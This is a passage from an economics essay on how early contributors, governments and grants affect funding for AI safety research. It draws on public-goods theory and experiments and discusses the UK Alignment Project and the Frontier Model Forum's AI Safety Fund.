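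In the examples so far, every extra dollar buys a little more research, but some projects yield nothing until they reach a certain size, just as half a bridge carries no traffic. James Andreoni's *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fund-Raising* (1998) shows that such a project can fail even when the donors all want it to succeed.

Suppose the organisers want to build a secure computing facility where outside researchers can test dangerous models. It costs 100 million dollars, and a smaller sum would buy nothing useful. A and B would each get 70 million dollars of benefit from it. If both pay 50 million, each comes out 20 million ahead, and neither wants to pull out because the project would collapse. But neither would pay for the facility alone, because that would mean spending 100 million to get a benefit of 70 million. Both paying 50 million is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both paying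 nothing, and the two developers could be stuck there for years even though they agree that the facility is a good idea.

Now suppose a foundation puts in 40 million first. That leaves a gap of 60 million, and either developer would rather fill it alone than go without the facility, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to give nothing. They may still argue over who pays, but the facility gets built in every equilibrium where neither developer randomizes. If the foundation put in only 20 million, the gap would be 80 million, which neither developer would fill alone. The project could then still fail, in which case the 20 million would have achieved nothing.

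The seed has to exceed $30 million here. A seed just above that amount brings in almost $70 million from the developers, or more than two dollars for each dollar of seed money. Any further seed money replaces money the developers would have contributed. If A and B would have agreed to split the cost anyway, all of the seed money replaces theirs. An organiser who wants to use a foundation's money well therefore has to judge whether the developers would fund the project without it.

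A could also go first by pledging 31 million. B would then have to choose between paying 69 million for something worth 70 million to it and having no facility. A selfish B would pay, but a real B might well refuse, as some students did when leaders gave too little. As in Varian's model, the leader pushes most of the cost onto the follower, but here doing so can't shrink the project. Vesterlund points out that Andreoni's result, unlike Varian's, doesn't depend on the leader being unable to give again.

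With many small donors, the seed has to cover much more of the cost. If ten developers each valued the facility at 15 million, they would together gain 150 million from it, but none would fill a gap larger than 15 million alone. The seed would therefore have to be at least 85 million to rule out failure.

The best-known field experiment on seed money is John List and David Lucking-Reiley's *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002). They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida on behalf of a university research centre that wanted to buy computers at $3,000 each. The letters said that the centre had already raised 10, 33 or 67 percent of the cost of a computer, and half the letters promised refunds if the appeal missed its target. Raising the seed from 10 to 67 percent increased contributions nearly sixfold, because more people gave and the average gift was larger.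 Promising a refund increased contributions by about 20 percent.

This effect is very large and in the direction Andreoni predicted. But a seed of 67 percent still left about $1,000 to raise, far more than most people send in reply to a letter, so hardly anyone could have thought their own gift would complete the purchase. Donors may have taken the seed money as a sign that somebody had vetted the centre, or they may just have liked joining an appeal that was going well. Because every household was told about some seed money, the experiment shows that a large seed works better than a small one, but not how either compares with none.

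Much of what a safety research fund pays for has no threshold, because the fund can make grants to academics one at a time. Andreoni's mechanism applies to large, indivisible projects, such as a dedicated computing cluster, a permanent institute, or a testing facility with military-grade security. The developers would have to agree roughly on a project's minimum cost, because they would have no clear reason to fill a funding gap they couldn't measure.

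They would also have to be individually unwilling to pay for the whole thing. The largest developers could afford almost any safety project proposed so far, so their willingness depends on how much they would gain from it. If A valued the facility at 120 million dollars, A would build it alone and there would be no trap. Seed money is most useful for projects that are too expensive for any one company to justify but that two or three together would easily find worthwhile.

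### Followers who return a favour

The remaining assumption is that followers are selfish. Economists have mostly studied this assumption with a "linear" public-goods game. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 or 25 tokens per round, and every token put into the shared pot pays each player 0.4 tokens. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, and the other three gain 1.2 in total. Selfish players should give nothing, whether or not anyone contributes first.

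A selfish follower therefore has no contribution to withdraw when the leader gives more, so this design can't show crowding out. These experiments can measure how strongly a leader's generosity encourages followers to give when crowding out doesn't offset it.

People tend to give more when a leader contributes first. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's *Leading-by-Example* pooled individual decisions from 14 experiments in which the experimenters assigned the leader's role. On average, players gave 37.9 percent of their tokens in groups without a leader and 50.7 percent in groups with one. In the 11 experiments that included both kinds of group, having a leader added 11 to 13 percentage points. Followers gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader, but this figure probably overstates the leader's influence, because the groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds and leaders were also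 reacting to what their followers had done before.

The meta-analysis *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) similarly finds that leadership raises contributions significantly, with followers giving about 79 percent of what the leader gives. Leaders earn less than followers, who get the same benefit for less money, and only a small proportion of players are willing to lead. However, leaders usually earn at least as much as the average player in a group without a leader.

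Cartwright, Lovett and Stepanova (2017) explain in *The first follower effect in a public good game* why even a selfish person could profit from leading. The leader loses 0.6 on each token contributed but gets back 0.4 for every token that others give in response. If three followers each respond with 0.7 tokens, the leader gets back 0.84, which is more than the 0.6 lost. In a group of two, the same response would return only 0.28. A leader therefore gains more in a larger group if followers keep responding as strongly, but Eisenkopf and Kölpin found signs that followers respond less in larger groups.

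Experiments differ on whether leading raises contributions. *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* (Yu and Kocher, 2020) lists five studies in which it did and six in which the effect was weak or not significant. Almost all of these studies found that followers gave more when leaders gave more. Leading can still have little overall effect, because stingy leaders lower contributions and generous ones raise them.

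In *The economics of the telethon* (Masclet, Willinger and Figuières, 2007), French students gave more when they contributed one after another than when they contributed simultaneously, provided they could see what earlier players had given. When they couldn't, contributing in sequence made no difference.

### Volunteers and first followers

How the leader comes to lead matters. Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, let any member of a group go first by contributing within 60 seconds. They then imposed the resulting sequence of leaders on other groups. Cartwright and colleagues compared four arrangements in groups of five, including one where a single "first follower" responded to the leader before everyone else. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the players' tokens.

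| Experiment | Arrangement | Share of tokens given |
|---|---|---|
| Rivas and Sutter | No leader | 40 |
| Rivas and Sutter | Volunteer goes first | 63 |
| Rivas and Sutter | Imposed leader goes first | 35 |
| Rivas and Sutter | Imposed leader goes last | 44 |
| Cartwright and colleagues | One leader, then everyone else | 35 |
| Cartwright and colleagues | Leader, first follower, then the rest | 53 |
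| Cartwright and colleagues | Two leaders at once, then the rest | 45 |
| Cartwright and colleagues | One player after another | 33 |

Groups with volunteer leaders gave far more than groups with imposed leaders, which gave no more than groups without a leader. Followers gave less than their leader by a similar amount in both cases, so both leaders and followers gave more when the leader had volunteered. This may be partly because people who volunteer to go first intend to give a lot, whereas an imposed leader could be anyone. Followers may also think better of someone who didn't have to go first.

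There is less evidence on elected leaders. After 16 rounds, Rivas and Sutter's groups voted on whether to keep allowing leadership, which required unanimous support. The groups that had cooperated most tended to vote yes and kept cooperating, so we can infer little about whether the vote helped. Yu and Kocher describe an experiment by Ananyev in which players voted on what type of member should lead. Most wanted someone who gained a lot from the shared pot, but leading by example didn't raise contributions in that experiment.

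Groups with a first follower contributed more in total than groups with a lone leader, although Cartwright and colleagues had expected a lone leader to do best. The gap was only marginally significant, with eight groups in the first-follower arrangement and five with a lone leader, so the finding needs repeating. First followers matched about 80 percent of the leader's contribution, compared with about 60 percent for later ones. Leaders also gave more when they had a first follower, perhaps because they felt less alone in making a sacrifice, though this difference could easily be chance. If the finding holds up, an organiser who has secured one developer should find a second and announce its contribution before approaching the rest.

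### Would developers reciprocate?

The players in most of these games were identical, so matching the leader was an obvious fair response, but developers differ in size, wealth and how much they would gain from safety research. Yu and Kocher studied groups in which two members earned 0.8 from each token in the pot and the other two earned 0.4. Imposed leaders of either type had no clear effect on contributions. Low-benefit members who volunteered to lead raised contributions, but the others gave so much less than these leaders that fewer low-benefit members volunteered as the rounds went on. When nobody volunteered, contributions were extremely low.

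Something similar could happen to a small safety-minded company that pays first in the hope of shaming its larger competitors into contributing. The competitors may give something, but less than their share, and the small company may decide not to pay first again.

Followers also seem to reward a leader's sacrifice rather than the size of the contribution. Yu and Kocher cite several experiments in which leaders had less influence if setting a good example cost them nothing or if they were generously compensated for leading. This helps to explain why followers in Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund's Wisconsin experiment gave so little when a leader bought 8 units or more. Those leaders bought close to what a selfish person would have bought alone, so followers could reasonably feel that the leader had done them no favour.

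In the example of A and B, A's pledge of 100 million dollars is likewise the amount that suits A best, so B doesn't owe A anything in return. A little goodwill might still bring in some money, because B's next dollar would cost it only 40 cents on balance and give A a full dollar of benefit. A would have to pledge more than 100 million to make a visible sacrifice, but each extra million would also make B's own contribution less useful. The 0.7 from the linear games is therefore too optimistic for a fund in which each added dollar does less good than the last. It is more relevant while the fund is so small that another dollar from anybody would do a lot of good.

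For reciprocity to work among developers, each would have to believe that the first payer voluntarily took on a real cost, and would need some idea of what a comparable payment of its own would be. A developer that receives early access to the results or a seat on the committee that chooses projects in return will look less generous to its competitors. The people deciding would also need the freedom to act on goodwill. Managers who know and respect their counterparts at another lab might want to match its pledge, but they may have to justify the expense to investors who don't share that goodwill.

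Leaders can raise contributions more if they can also exclude, reward or punish other members. Groups in Rivas and Sutter's experiment gave 83 percent of their tokens when the leader could exclude a member for a round, and Gürerk and colleagues found that rewards and punishments both raised contributions more than example alone. A developer usually has no such power over its competitors, so it has to rely on example.

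The opening pledge is important. Gächter and Renner found that leaders strongly influence followers' initial beliefs about one another's generosity, and that these beliefs put the group on a path the leader can hardly correct afterwards. A developer that opens with a token amount, planning to give more once others join, may find that they have already settled on token amounts too.

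## What changes when the leader is a government?

A government that goes first usually pays with taxes. If it taxes the same developers it hopes will contribute, they may count the tax as part of their contribution and give that much less. A company's early pledge, by contrast, takes no money from the other companies.

The theory behind this worry is closely tied to a proof by Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, that moving money between contributors leaves the total unchanged, even if their tastes differ. According to Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, Warr had observed in 1982 that a small government grant also leaves the total unchanged if contributors pay for it through fixed taxes. Economists call this neutrality.

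### Why a tax on contributors adds nothing

The two developers in the earlier example have 500 million dollars each and together give 111 million when they choose at the same time. Each gives until its spending on other projects is four times the fund's total. Together they therefore spend eight times the fund's total on other projects, so the fund gets a ninth of their combined billion dollars.

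Now the government taxes each developer 20 million and puts the 40 million into the fund. There is still a billion dollars to divide, and each developer still wants the same ratio of four to one, so the fund still ends up with 111 million. Each developer cuts its gift by the 20 million it paid in tax. If the government takes the whole 40 million from A instead, A cuts its gift by 40 million and B changes nothing. Warr's general proof adds up the contributors' budgets in the same way, so the total depends only on their combined income.

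| Who pays for the grant (millions of dollars) | Grant | A gives | B gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 0 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 111.1 |
| A and B, 20 each | 40 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 111.1 |
| A alone | 40 | 15.6 | 55.6 | 111.1 |
| Households that gave nothing | 40 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 115.6 |
| A and B, 80 each | 160 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

The prediction was fairly accurate when *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested it in a laboratory by unexpectedly moving income between group members. Total contributions didn't change, although individuals adjusted their own gifts by less than the theory predicts.

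### Where neutrality fails

Governments tax many people who would never have paid into a safety fund. Suppose the 40 million comes from households that gave nothing. The developers still have their billion, so there is now 1,040 million to divide, and the fund receives a ninth of that, or 115.6 million. This is only 4.4 million more than before, because the developers withdraw the other 35.6 million. They spend it on their own projects, which for an AI company include building more capable models. Households would have to value each extra dollar of research at nine dollars to get their money's worth. So neutrality can be roughly right in practice even when it doesn't hold exactly.

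The offset is complete in the logarithmic example, where A gives 100 million and B gives nothing. A's target for the fund doesn't depend on how rich A is, so A cuts its gift by the full 40 million, to 60 million, whoever pays the tax. The fund stays at 100 million, but if the government collects the tax from B, it at least makes a free-rider contribute.

A government can overcome the offset by spending enough. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that large transfers change who contributes, and so change the total. If the government taxes A and B 80 million each, they can withdraw only the 55.6 million each was giving, and the fund grows to 160 million. If it funds a grant from households instead, the developers stop giving once the grant reaches 125 million, and every further dollar adds a full dollar to the fund. Andreoni and Bergstrom argue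 that this matters in practice, because voluntary giving by a large group falls so far short of the efficient amount that a government aiming for efficiency would tax past the point where contributors can fully offset it. For these two developers the efficient total is 200 million, which a tax of 100 million on each would reach.

Subsidising gifts can also work, depending on how the government collects the money. If it fixes everyone's tax bill in advance and puts whatever is left after subsidies into the fund, small subsidies achieve nothing, because each subsidy payment comes out of the government's own contribution. A developer still has to give up a dollar to enlarge the fund by a dollar. If instead each developer's tax bill is a fixed share of what the subsidies cost, others pay part of the subsidy on its gift, so giving is cheaper. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that a higher subsidy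 rate then always enlarges the fund, as long as contributors would want more of both the public good and other things if they were richer.

Neutrality also depends on donors caring only about the size of the fund. Andreoni argued that people get some private satisfaction, a "warm glow", from the act of giving, so government money replaces only part of their gifts. Suppose A values the fund at 100 ln G and also gets 20 ln g from its own contribution g. Leaving B aside, A would give 120 million. If the government adds 40 million, A cuts its gift to 89 million, and the total rises to 129 million. The result is the same even if A pays the tax, because paying a tax doesn't give A the same satisfaction as giving.

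Companies presumably don't feel a warm glow from giving, but a developer that gives for reputation or influence also has less reason to cut its contribution when a government contributes. In this example, A still withdraws about 78 cents for each dollar of the grant, so the private benefit has to be quite large before the crowding out becomes small.

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails, even among identical countries, if contributors take into account how their contributions affect the prices of other goods. In safety research, the obvious examples are the price of computing power and the salaries of experienced researchers. A large government grant might bid up those salaries, and total funding would then rise by a larger percentage than the amount of research.

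### How much do grants displace in practice?

Most of the evidence concerns charities. It is hard to interpret because an event such as a hurricane brings in both grants and donations, which can make it look as though grants attract donors. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used statistical methods meant to remove this bias. They analysed tax returns filed between 1985 and 2002 by more than 8,000 American charities working in areas such as housing, food and social services.

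A $1,000 government grant reduced donations to charities by $727 because the charities cut their fundraising. They spent $137 less on it after receiving the grant, and since a dollar of fundraising brought in more than five dollars of donations, this lost them $772. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving $45 more. The estimated fall in donations depends on which charities are in the sample. It ranged from 55 to 77 percent of the grant when one type of charity was dropped at a time, and exceeded 100 percent when environmental or youth charities were added. Reduced fundraising accounted for most of the fall in every version.

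In an earlier study of 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations, Andreoni and Payne found that a $1,000 grant cut spending on fundraising by $265 in the arts and $54 in social services. Managers may regard fundraising as a necessary evil, and watchdogs mark charities down for spending a lot on it. Many donors probably don't know about the grant when they give.

A government can't easily stop a well-informed donor from giving less in response to a public grant, but it could reduce crowding out by requiring the recipient to keep fundraising as a condition of the grant. Otherwise, the director of a safety fund who has just received a large public grant may prioritize other work over asking developers for money.

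Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, found that large grants from Britain's National Lottery didn't reduce charities' other income, and saw signs that they increased it among medium-sized charities. The study used about 5,000 applications and compared successful and unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision, including those that had narrowly won or lost. It isn't quite a test of neutrality, because the money came from lottery tickets rather than taxes. Most of the grants also paid for something new, such as an extra service, so there was less existing money to displace. A new safety research programme would be more like these projects than like a charity's general budget.

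De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, pooled the published estimates. About two thirds showed crowding out and one third crowding in. An extra dollar of government support was associated with a 64-cent fall in private donations in laboratory experiments and a 6-cent rise in the other data.

Neither the laboratory average nor the field average is a safe guide. Laboratory participants know exactly how much the recipient already has, which real donors rarely do. In one experiment described in IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, some donors started with $18 and a recipient with $2, while others started with $15 and a recipient with $5, which has the same effect as a $3 tax and grant. In the field data, popular causes attract money from both governments and private donors, so some of the apparent crowding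 in may reflect a cause's popularity rather than the effect of grants. The same review mentions a study in which American state lotteries for education reduced people's education-related donations by 8 percent, partly because some states advertised the lottery money heavily. This is consistent with the idea that donors respond to grants they have heard about. However, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compared four theories in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* and concluded that none of them explains the varied results well enough.

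AI developers are much better informed than the typical donor. There are few of them, they follow government announcements closely, and their staff can judge what a grant will buy. In this respect they resemble laboratory participants, or perhaps charitable foundations, which give less to a charity that has received a government grant, according to some evidence cited by Andreoni and colleagues. The fundraising channel should be weaker, because asking five companies for money costs much less than writing to fifty thousand households.

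Private funding for research may respond to government grants differently from charitable giving in general. Andreoni and colleagues also cite a study by Payne in which government grants to universities increased private donations to them. But a university's donors are mostly people who admire it, while a developer is deciding whether to pay for research it could get for free. Developers therefore seem more likely than ordinary donors to cut back in response to a grant, though nobody has estimated the effect for them. A grant can only displace money that somebody was going to give, so if developers would have put little into shared research anyway, even complete crowding out would cost the fund little.

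### Why the largest ally pays most

When the contributors are countries, usually nobody can tax them all, so contributions are again voluntary. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser (1966) analysed this problem in military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. If one ally's forces deter an attack on any member, then defence is a public good within the alliance. The largest member has the most to lose and would spend a lot even if it stood alone. That spending already provides most of the defence the smaller members want, so the largest pays more than its size alone would imply. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, as expected, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence.

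Under neutrality, a small difference in income produces a large difference in contributions. Faias and colleagues explain that contributors with the same preferences end up spending the same amount on everything else, whatever their incomes, so the richer one's entire advantage goes into the public good. If A has 520 million dollars and B has 480 million, instead of 500 million each, they still contribute 111 million in total. But A, who is 8 percent richer, now gives 75.6 million, more than twice B's 35.6 million.

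A treaty could charge each country in proportion to its benefit, an arrangement known as a Lindahl equilibrium, but Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) point out that this doesn't necessarily leave every country better off than having no treaty. In the logarithmic example, A would pay 100 million and B 60 million towards the efficient total of 160 million. A would gain 47 million, but B would lose about 32 million because it currently gets a fund of 100 million for free, so B would refuse to sign. Buchholz and colleagues find that every country gains when incomes aren't too unequal or when there are many countries, because the shortfall without a treaty is then so large.

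*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. If safety research were worth more to countries with larger AI industries, the alliance model would predict that the United States would pay for nearly all of it while other countries free-rode.

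A country's stake in safety depends on more than the size of its industry. A country with no large developers could suffer just as badly from a serious accident, and it has fewer profits to set against the risk. Its government might well want more safety research than the government of the country leading in AI development. Olson and Zeckhauser's argument is about who values the good most, which was easier to guess from the size of the economy in the case of defence. They also noted that the burden is shared more evenly when a country's spending serves its own purposes as well as the alliance's. A state that funds safety research partly to train its own scientists is spending in this way.

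### Acting alone before the others agree

Environmentalists have often urged countries to cut pollution without waiting for a treaty. In *Global Environmental Problems: The Effects of Unilateral Actions Taken by One Country* (1991), the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel examined what happens when a country cuts its emissions by more than its self-interest requires. If the countries don't negotiate, the other country has less to gain from its own cuts and relaxes them somewhat. Total emissions still fall, but ordinary crowding out makes the drop smaller than the first country's extra cut.

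Hoel's more troubling result is that a country can weaken its position in later negotiations by promising to act whatever their outcome. Each country's bargaining strength depends on how it would fare if the talks failed, and the promise makes failure less harmful to the other side.

In the logarithmic example, suppose governments A and B negotiate over the fund and split any gain from an agreement equally. If the talks failed, A would give $100 million and B nothing. They therefore agree on the efficient $160 million, with A paying about $139 million and B about $21 million. Now suppose A, hoping to set a good example, announces before the talks that it will give $130 million whatever happens. B can then leave the talks and still have a $130 million fund without contributing. The two still agree on $160 million, but A pays about $149 million and B about $11 million, so the announcement costs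 A about $10 million without enlarging the fund.

In this example, A's promise doesn't reduce the amount of research, because a dollar from either government buys the same thing and the two always find it worthwhile to reach 160. In Hoel's model, however, one country's early emissions cuts can change the agreement so much that total emissions end up higher than if both countries had behaved selfishly.

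The argument holds only if the negotiation has a good chance of succeeding. If the talks fail, the fund is 130 million with A's promise, compared with 100 million without it. A government that expects no agreement for years has little bargaining strength to protect by waiting, and waiting would mean years with less research.

The main reply to Hoel is that acting early can change what other countries know or what it costs them to follow. Suppose B values a testing programme at 60 million dollars but believes it would cost 80 million. If A sets one up for 40 million, B has a good reason to copy it. This works only if costs are similar in both countries, and A could equally discover that the programme costs 90 million. This resembles the case of the informed donor whose gift persuades others, except that B sees the cost directly and doesn't have to infer anything from A's willingness to pay.

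Early action can also produce technology that others adopt. Hoel later modeled this with Rolf Golombek. In their model, one country's research lowers other countries' costs of cutting emissions, which may lead them to cut more as well.

### A state whose largest developers are abroad

The British government, whose AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, funds safety research while most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Unlike the developers' home governments, it can't tax them by more than they would have given. The money for its grants comes mainly from taxpayers who wouldn't have contributed, so strict neutrality doesn't apply. The danger is that foreign companies keep most of the benefit as money saved, as in the fourth row of the table. If a developer was about to pay for a line of research and Britain pays instead, British taxpayers have in effect given money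 to the developer's shareholders.

How likely a government grant is to replace a developer's own spending depends on the project. A developer would probably have paid for tests that it needs before releasing a product, so a grant for those would mostly replace its money. It is much less likely to have paid for exploratory work that may help the whole field in ten years, so a government gets more for its money by funding that work.

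Hoel's bargaining problem applies in a milder form. Such a state may later want the developers or their governments to share the cost, or to let its scientists test unreleased models. If everyone knows that it will fund the research regardless, it can't offer the funding in exchange. But it may have had little bargaining power to lose. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the gap between countries developing the most advanced AI and those mainly using it has left cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers. A medium-sized state with a respected research institute may be more likely to be heard than one that has withheld its money as a bargaining chip. This is a guess about diplomacy, which Hoel's model can't confirm or rule out.

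The reply about technology applies better to safety research than to emissions, because other countries can use a published safety method. Closing a coal plant doesn't automatically teach them how to replace their own. Small states also have people who can do this work. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

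Public research that makes safety cheaper may not lead others to spend more on it. If the benefits of safety are logarithmic, a developer that would spend $60 million on it will spend the same amount whatever the cost per unit. If public research halves that cost, the developer gets twice as much safety for the same money. A government that judged its early contribution only by whether others paid more would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

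The methods make foreign AI systems safer only if foreign developers use them. Those developers have good reason to use a method that also makes their products more reliable, and less reason to use one that slows a model down or delays its release. A government can require some methods in AI systems sold in its own market, but that requirement doesn't cover models that a company uses only inside its laboratories abroad.

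## What have the existing AI safety funds shown?

The Alignment Project, a British fund, is the closest thing so far to a real test of leading by example in AI safety funding. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. Less than seven months later it had £27 million, and OpenAI and Microsoft had joined. An older fund, which four developers and several philanthropists announced in 2023, hasn't visibly grown. The public record doesn't show whether the Alignment Project's early donors drew in the later ones, or whether the older fund's donors failed to attract others.

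### How the Alignment Project grew

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside Britain's technology ministry, runs the project. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists nine partners that joined the institute at the launch: two British research funders, two Canadian institutes, three private funders (Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund) and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

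Researchers could apply to the UK's £15 million AI alignment project for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital for start-ups working on alignment. Anthropic also supplied computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Only Amazon's contribution had a published figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the £15 million was British public money or how much was cash.

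It is also unclear who led. The ten funders announced their support together, so the institute may have committed first and then persuaded the rest, or they may all have negotiated at once. The order is clear only after the launch, when the government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join. Schmidt Sciences (2025) also said the project was looking for supporters from any sector. The whole July coalition was therefore the leader for donors who came later.

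Six more funders had joined by 20 February 2026, when ministers announced the new money at the end of an AI summit in India. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists £5.6 million from OpenAI but gives no figure for Microsoft. The other new funders were the Australian government's AI safety institute and three private funders. The fund had grown by £12 million, so £6.4 million came from donors whose individual amounts aren't public. Some of that may have come from founding members who increased their contributions.

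The AI Security Institute announced its first 60 grants at the same time. It had shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

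Much of the work that won funding is exploratory, the kind that developers are least likely to have paid for otherwise. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, including what happens when designers make a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

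If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The original £15 million would have funded about 33 projects of that size, so the later money may have nearly doubled the number of grants.

That growth didn't lead to a second round. In February the government expected one to open in the summer, and in March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Although the fund had paused, the government still supported the institute as a whole. In October it promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

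### Why did OpenAI join?

OpenAI explained its $7.5 million gift in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company considers itself well placed to do research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, but believes labs have no special advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working.

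OpenAI chose this fund for more practical reasons. The institute was already running a grant programme and had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI's money would let the institute fund more of them in the current round, without a new selection process and without OpenAI influencing the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy, another new partner, would help administer the grant.

These reasons best fit the idea that an early contributor can make it cheaper for others to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer values a typical project at £500,000 and the research costs £450,000. If the developer ran its own programme, finding and checking proposals would add £100,000 per funded project. It would lose £50,000 on each project, so it wouldn't start. Once the institute has paid for the checking, the developer can fund a project from the list and gain £50,000.

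In this example, the leader's spending on selection brings in money that its spending on research would not. If the institute funds the best proposals itself, it leaves fewer for the developer to fund, but if it identifies good proposals that it can't afford, the developer can fund those.

People who can select grants do seem to be scarce. An essay on the blog The Counterfactual estimates that the whole AI safety field has roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers. It also reports that the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave out $140 million in 2025, with three investigators handling the grants. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that the team was often short of people to assess grants.

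OpenAI's reasons fit less well with the signalling theory, in which a follower infers the value of the research from the size of the leader's sacrifice. OpenAI employs alignment researchers who could read the proposals themselves. It did mention the expert review, but that review would have been just as informative if Britain had put half as much money into grants. The institute may well have passed on useful information, but it could have done so without making a large contribution.

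Reputation could also have mattered. At an international summit, Britain's deputy prime minister publicly thanked OpenAI for its gift. The institute also tests advanced models and advises the government on their risks, which gives developers another reason to stay on good terms with it. A company would be unlikely to mention such motives in its announcement, so the fact that OpenAI didn't is only weak evidence against them. Anthropic had been a member since the launch, and OpenAI may not have wanted to be missing from a list that included its competitor.

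Lower costs best fit what OpenAI wrote, but they explain why it chose this fund better than why it decided to give. If OpenAI had already set aside $7.5 million for independent research, the institute's programme affected only where the money went.

### The Frontier Model Forum's fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. That October they announced an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million. Four philanthropic donors joined them: Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) described this as initial funding and said more was expected from other partners. A footnote said the Packard Foundation hadn't yet formally committed its share.

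Earlier that year, the companies had also made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. They presented the fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment, so they may have been responding to the American government more than to one another.

No new donors have appeared publicly since then. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* still gave the total as over $10 million and named the same sources, except that it listed Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Sciences, instead of Schmidt himself. The original donors could have added small amounts without changing that description, but there is no sign of growth like the Alignment Project's.

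The fund has made two rounds of grants. An early grant helped the non-profit SecureBio develop the Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* presents the test as a way to find out whether AI models could help people do dangerous work with viruses. The second call for proposals closed in January 2025. In June the Meridian Institute, which had been running the fund independently, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. In December the Forum named 11 recipients, which had received more than $5 million between them. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

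This history suggests that a pool of reviewed proposals is not enough to attract donors. The Forum chose the 11 projects from more than 100, so it probably had good ones left over too, but no new donor publicly funded them. The most likely donors, the large developers, had already paid. Others may have been reluctant to add money to a fund that the developers' own industry body was now managing. The two funds also differ in who started them, what they pay for and when they raised money, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

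Four of the fund's donors, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, later supported the Alignment Project, so the fund's lack of growth does not mean that they lost interest in shared research.

### How large are these sums?

Both funds are small compared with what independent philanthropy now provides. FAR.AI, one of the 11 recipients in the Forum's second round, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, about three times the announced size of the AI Safety Fund. Its supporters included Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

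In July 2026, Coefficient Giving promised up to $160 million to a single organisation, Resolution. Resolution works on mathematical theory and careful experiments in alignment, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant.

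The extra $52 million doesn't depend on what other donors give, so it isn't a conditional pledge in the sense that matters for free-riding. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results, so any later donors may be responding to those results rather than to Coefficient Giving's early commitment. Resolution is also a minor grantmaker, because a small part of the base grant is meant for other researchers and shared infrastructure.

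The table puts these amounts in millions of dollars, with pounds converted at about 1.34 dollars.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | 7.5 |
| AI Safety Fund | over 10 |
| Commitments to FAR.AI in 2025 | over 30 |
| Alignment Project after its growth | over 36 |
| Britain's separate Safeguarded AI programme | 79 |
| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants in 2025 | 140 |
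| Resolution grant | 108 to 160 |
| Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 | over 12,000 |

The figure for Anthropic comes from CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* and covers all of Anthropic's operating costs, not just safety. At that rate, the company spent about as much in a day as the Alignment Project has raised from all its donors. A gift the size of OpenAI's is too small to show how much a company that large values the research.

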